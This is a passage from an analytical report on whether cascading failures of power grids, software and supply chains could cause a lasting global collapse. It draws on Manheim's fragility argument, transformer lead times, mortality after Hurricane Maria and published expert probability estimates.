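If each part fails in 1 per cent of years, a system that needs all three of its parts fails in 3 per cent of years, and one that needs all 50 of its parts fails in about 40 per cent. Manheim gives the example of a farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers, and its neighbours may well need the same ones.

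Manheim argues that fragile parts would cause a collapse only if three other conditions held. First, people must be unable to return to simpler systems, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired. Second, failures must be rare enough that systems become too complex to maintain or replace before one occurs. Third, failures must either trigger one another or share a single cause.

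Some evidence supports each condition. After the 2011 tsunami, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had closed. Manheim also argues that companies will spend too little on reliability, because a company that fails does not pay for the damage to others. Moderate spending could even make matters worse, because failures would become rarer but still happen, and each would hit a more complex system.

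The formula's main weakness is that it assumes every part is essential. If a farm can use either of two suppliers, and each fails independently in 1 per cent of years, it loses both in only 0.01 per cent of years. New technology can therefore make a system safer by adding alternatives. Manheim accepts that engineers designed computer networks to be robust, though only against faults they expected. Manheim also wrote that the risk was "likely not yet critical".

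The hypothesis also sets no date, so a good record so far can't refute it, and it gives no probability for the next decade. It depends on fragility staying hard to detect. AI now finds software flaws much faster than people did, which could weaken that assumption if repairs keep up.

### Lost skills and AI across sectors

If automated systems failed for months, people would have to do the work by hand. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how skills decline as people rely on AI. In the model, a small improvement in AI can push a society past a threshold beyond which skills collapse, and rebuilding them takes far longer than losing them. Existing evidence supports the model's rates of skill loss, but not the threshold. Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, says that companies are cutting the staff who maintain their systems and replacing some of them with AI (quoted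 in Kitson, *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, 2026).

*Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that AI built into infrastructure could link failures in sectors that used to be separate. That is plausible if one model supplier serves power companies, hospitals and freight firms. But in the public incidents involving AI repair agents, the damage stayed within one company or service and its users.

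*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work, with no sudden takeover. This risk differs from a cascade, since a power grid could run perfectly while people lost control of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) connects the two by describing how small disruptions might weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

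*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A blackout that shut down data centres for months would interrupt that progress. Still, dependence on AI would make a cascade harder to stop if operators could no longer switch off a faulty system without losing the service it runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends limiting AI's role in high-risk or irreversible actions and keeping a way for people to take over.

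### Replacing large transformers

An outage usually lasts months only if equipment is broken and staff can't simply restart it. The standard example is the large power transformer, which changes the voltage between parts of a grid. Manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2010, American buyers waited 5 to 16 months for one (Reliamag, *The Aging Transformer Fleet*). In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks (EEPower, *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*), and pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. The growth of AI is probably making these waits longer, because data centres add to the demand.

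These waits are for new orders in normal times. After a disaster, a government could move damaged sites to the front of the queue and share out spares. In 2013 a sniper attack disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation, and Denkenberger and colleagues report that repairs took about a month. However, if a disaster also stopped the transformer factories, the wait might exceed four years.

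An ordinary cascade leaves most transformers intact because protective equipment disconnects them before they burn out, which is why Spain could restore its transmission grid in 16 hours. The wait for replacement transformers matters mainly when something physically destroys them, such as a severe solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere or a coordinated attack. Software can also destroy equipment, as the Stuxnet worm did with Iranian centrifuges. But its creators designed it to do so, and an accidental bug is much less likely to give damaging commands to many kinds of equipment at once.

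A blackout could also last a long time without much destruction. Texas's power grid came within minutes of a complete collapse in 2021, and grid officials said afterwards that restoring power could have taken weeks or months.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

The best modern evidence on months-long power outages comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed the grid on 20 September 2017. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that it took more than 200 days to restore power to most residents. After a month, power was back at only 9 of the 68 hospitals. About half of residents lost water and sanitation services, and dialysis centres apparently ran short of generator fuel, clean water and working telephones.

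*Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compares deaths in the six months after the storm with deaths in the same months a year earlier. The table lists the paper's count, the other estimates it reports, and a survey estimate cited in *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*.

| Method | Deaths |
|---|---|
| First official count | 64 |
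| Simple comparison with the previous year | 1,650 |
| Study for the Puerto Rican government | 2,975 |
| Review of estimates, allowing for people who left | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| Household survey | 4,645 |

The simple comparison gives too low an estimate because it doesn't account for the many people who left the island. Adjusting for this with Cowan and colleagues' population figures raises the estimate to about 2,200. The survey estimate is the least precise, with a 95 per cent range from 793 to 8,498. The first official count was far too low because it missed most indirect deaths. The death rate rose by 43 per cent for sepsis, 23 per cent for Alzheimer's disease and 18 per cent for cardiovascular disease, but hardly changed for cancer. This suggests that many people died because they could not get their usual care.

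Even 4,645 deaths would be about 0.14 per cent of a population of 3.3 million, roughly one-seventieth of the 10 per cent marker. Society in Puerto Rico did not collapse, although residents were without power for 84 days on average. But the island received food, fuel and equipment from outside, and people could leave. After a worldwide failure, there would be no unaffected place to send help or take people in. Puerto Rico is therefore good evidence that a region can survive months without power if it has outside help, but weak evidence about whether the world could do so without it. Maria also caused physical destruction, and its wind and floods caused some of the deaths.

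### Why cascades have stopped so far

No power line carries alternating current across an ocean, so a voltage collapse in Europe can't spread to America through the wires. Even neighbouring grids often disconnect early enough to stop a collapse from spreading, as France did from Spain. The largest blackout by population, in India in July 2012, hit an area with about 620 million people, and most of the supply was back within a day.

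Software faults can spread easily between continents, but the largest software outages have also been short or incomplete. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed less than 1 per cent of Windows computers. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reports that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 stopped email for more than 450 million users. That outage lasted about a day. In both cases, most other systems kept working, and people could use paper, telephones or another company's service.

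Varied equipment also limits the spread, but less than it appears to. Manheim cites Spectre, a group of security flaws that affected processors from competing manufacturers because they all used the same technique to run faster. The record of short outages is limited evidence that future outages will also be short, because it covers only a few decades and outage sizes have a heavy tail.

*Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that officials and AI experts expect months of disruption, which some call "Software Beirut", as AI exposes flaws in old systems. Many separate outages could do great harm without amounting to a global catastrophe, because working systems can help repair the failed ones.

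### The two cases step by step

| Step | Why it could happen | Why it might not | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure reaches most countries | Software updates can spread worldwide in minutes | Grids are separate and equipment varies | Record for software, judgement for grids |
| Power, communications and food distribution stop together | Each depends on the others | Some sites have generators, radios and stocks | Record for regions, judgement for the world |
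| The outage outlasts food stocks | Transformers can take years to replace | Accidental cascades rarely destroy equipment | Record for regions, judgement for the world |
| Improvisation fails | Skills have faded and nobody can send help | People find substitutes and share what they have | Mostly judgement |
| Civilisation never recovers | Easily reached fuels and minerals are gone, and knowledge may be lost | Survivors would still have books, tools and scrap metal | Judgement |

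An assessor who puts probabilities on these steps should estimate each one assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. For instance, outside help is very likely after a regional blackout but impossible after a worldwide one. Treating the steps as independent would make the final risk look too small.

Models are most helpful for the food step. *Assessing the impact of catastrophic electricity loss on the food supply chain* finds that famine could follow if a nuclear electromagnetic pulse hit most of the continental United States and recovery took a year. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) finds that the global food trade copes well with small disruptions but not with major ones.

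Famine would not be certain even then. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that farms without industry could produce 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare a year. That is nearly 2 billion tonnes on the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, and 8.2 billion people need about 1.6 billion tonnes. Subtracting seed and waste leaves a small margin. People would also have to survive until the first harvest and move the food without lorries.

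### Expert estimates

The most explicit probabilities come from Denkenberger and colleagues, who consider a loss of industry caused by the failure of electricity or other essential systems. They present two models because their judgements differed.

| Event | First model, average chance per year | Second model, average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a tenth of the world's industry | 3% | 0.4% |
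| Loss of nearly all industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |

The averages imply a 26 per cent chance of the near-total loss in a century under the first model and 9 per cent under the second. Both figures are informed guesses rather than measured frequencies. The first model's 90 per cent range runs from 0.01 to 1 per cent a year, and one member of the team supplied the second model's figures. Even though solar storms have a physical record, the estimates the researchers cite for one as strong as the great storm of 1859 range from once in about 3,000 years to more than once a century. Several of the researchers also work for an organisation that promotes preparation for such disasters.

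Nearly all the causes they consider are attacks, wars, solar storms or pandemics. A pandemic comes closest to an accidental cascade. In their scenario, so many workers are ill or afraid to come in that small faults go unrepaired, the grid fails, and too few staff remain to restart it. Covid-19 did not cause this, but a much deadlier disease might. They don't estimate the chance that a software fault or an overloaded grid would end industry worldwide without such a shock. They think even a total loss of industry would be unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

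Government assessments don't settle whether a cascade could threaten civilisation. Britain's risk register puts the chance of the national electricity grid failing at 1 to 5 per cent over its assessment period, according to The Record, but that would be a regional disaster. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US government, covers six hazards, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, but not accidental infrastructure failure.
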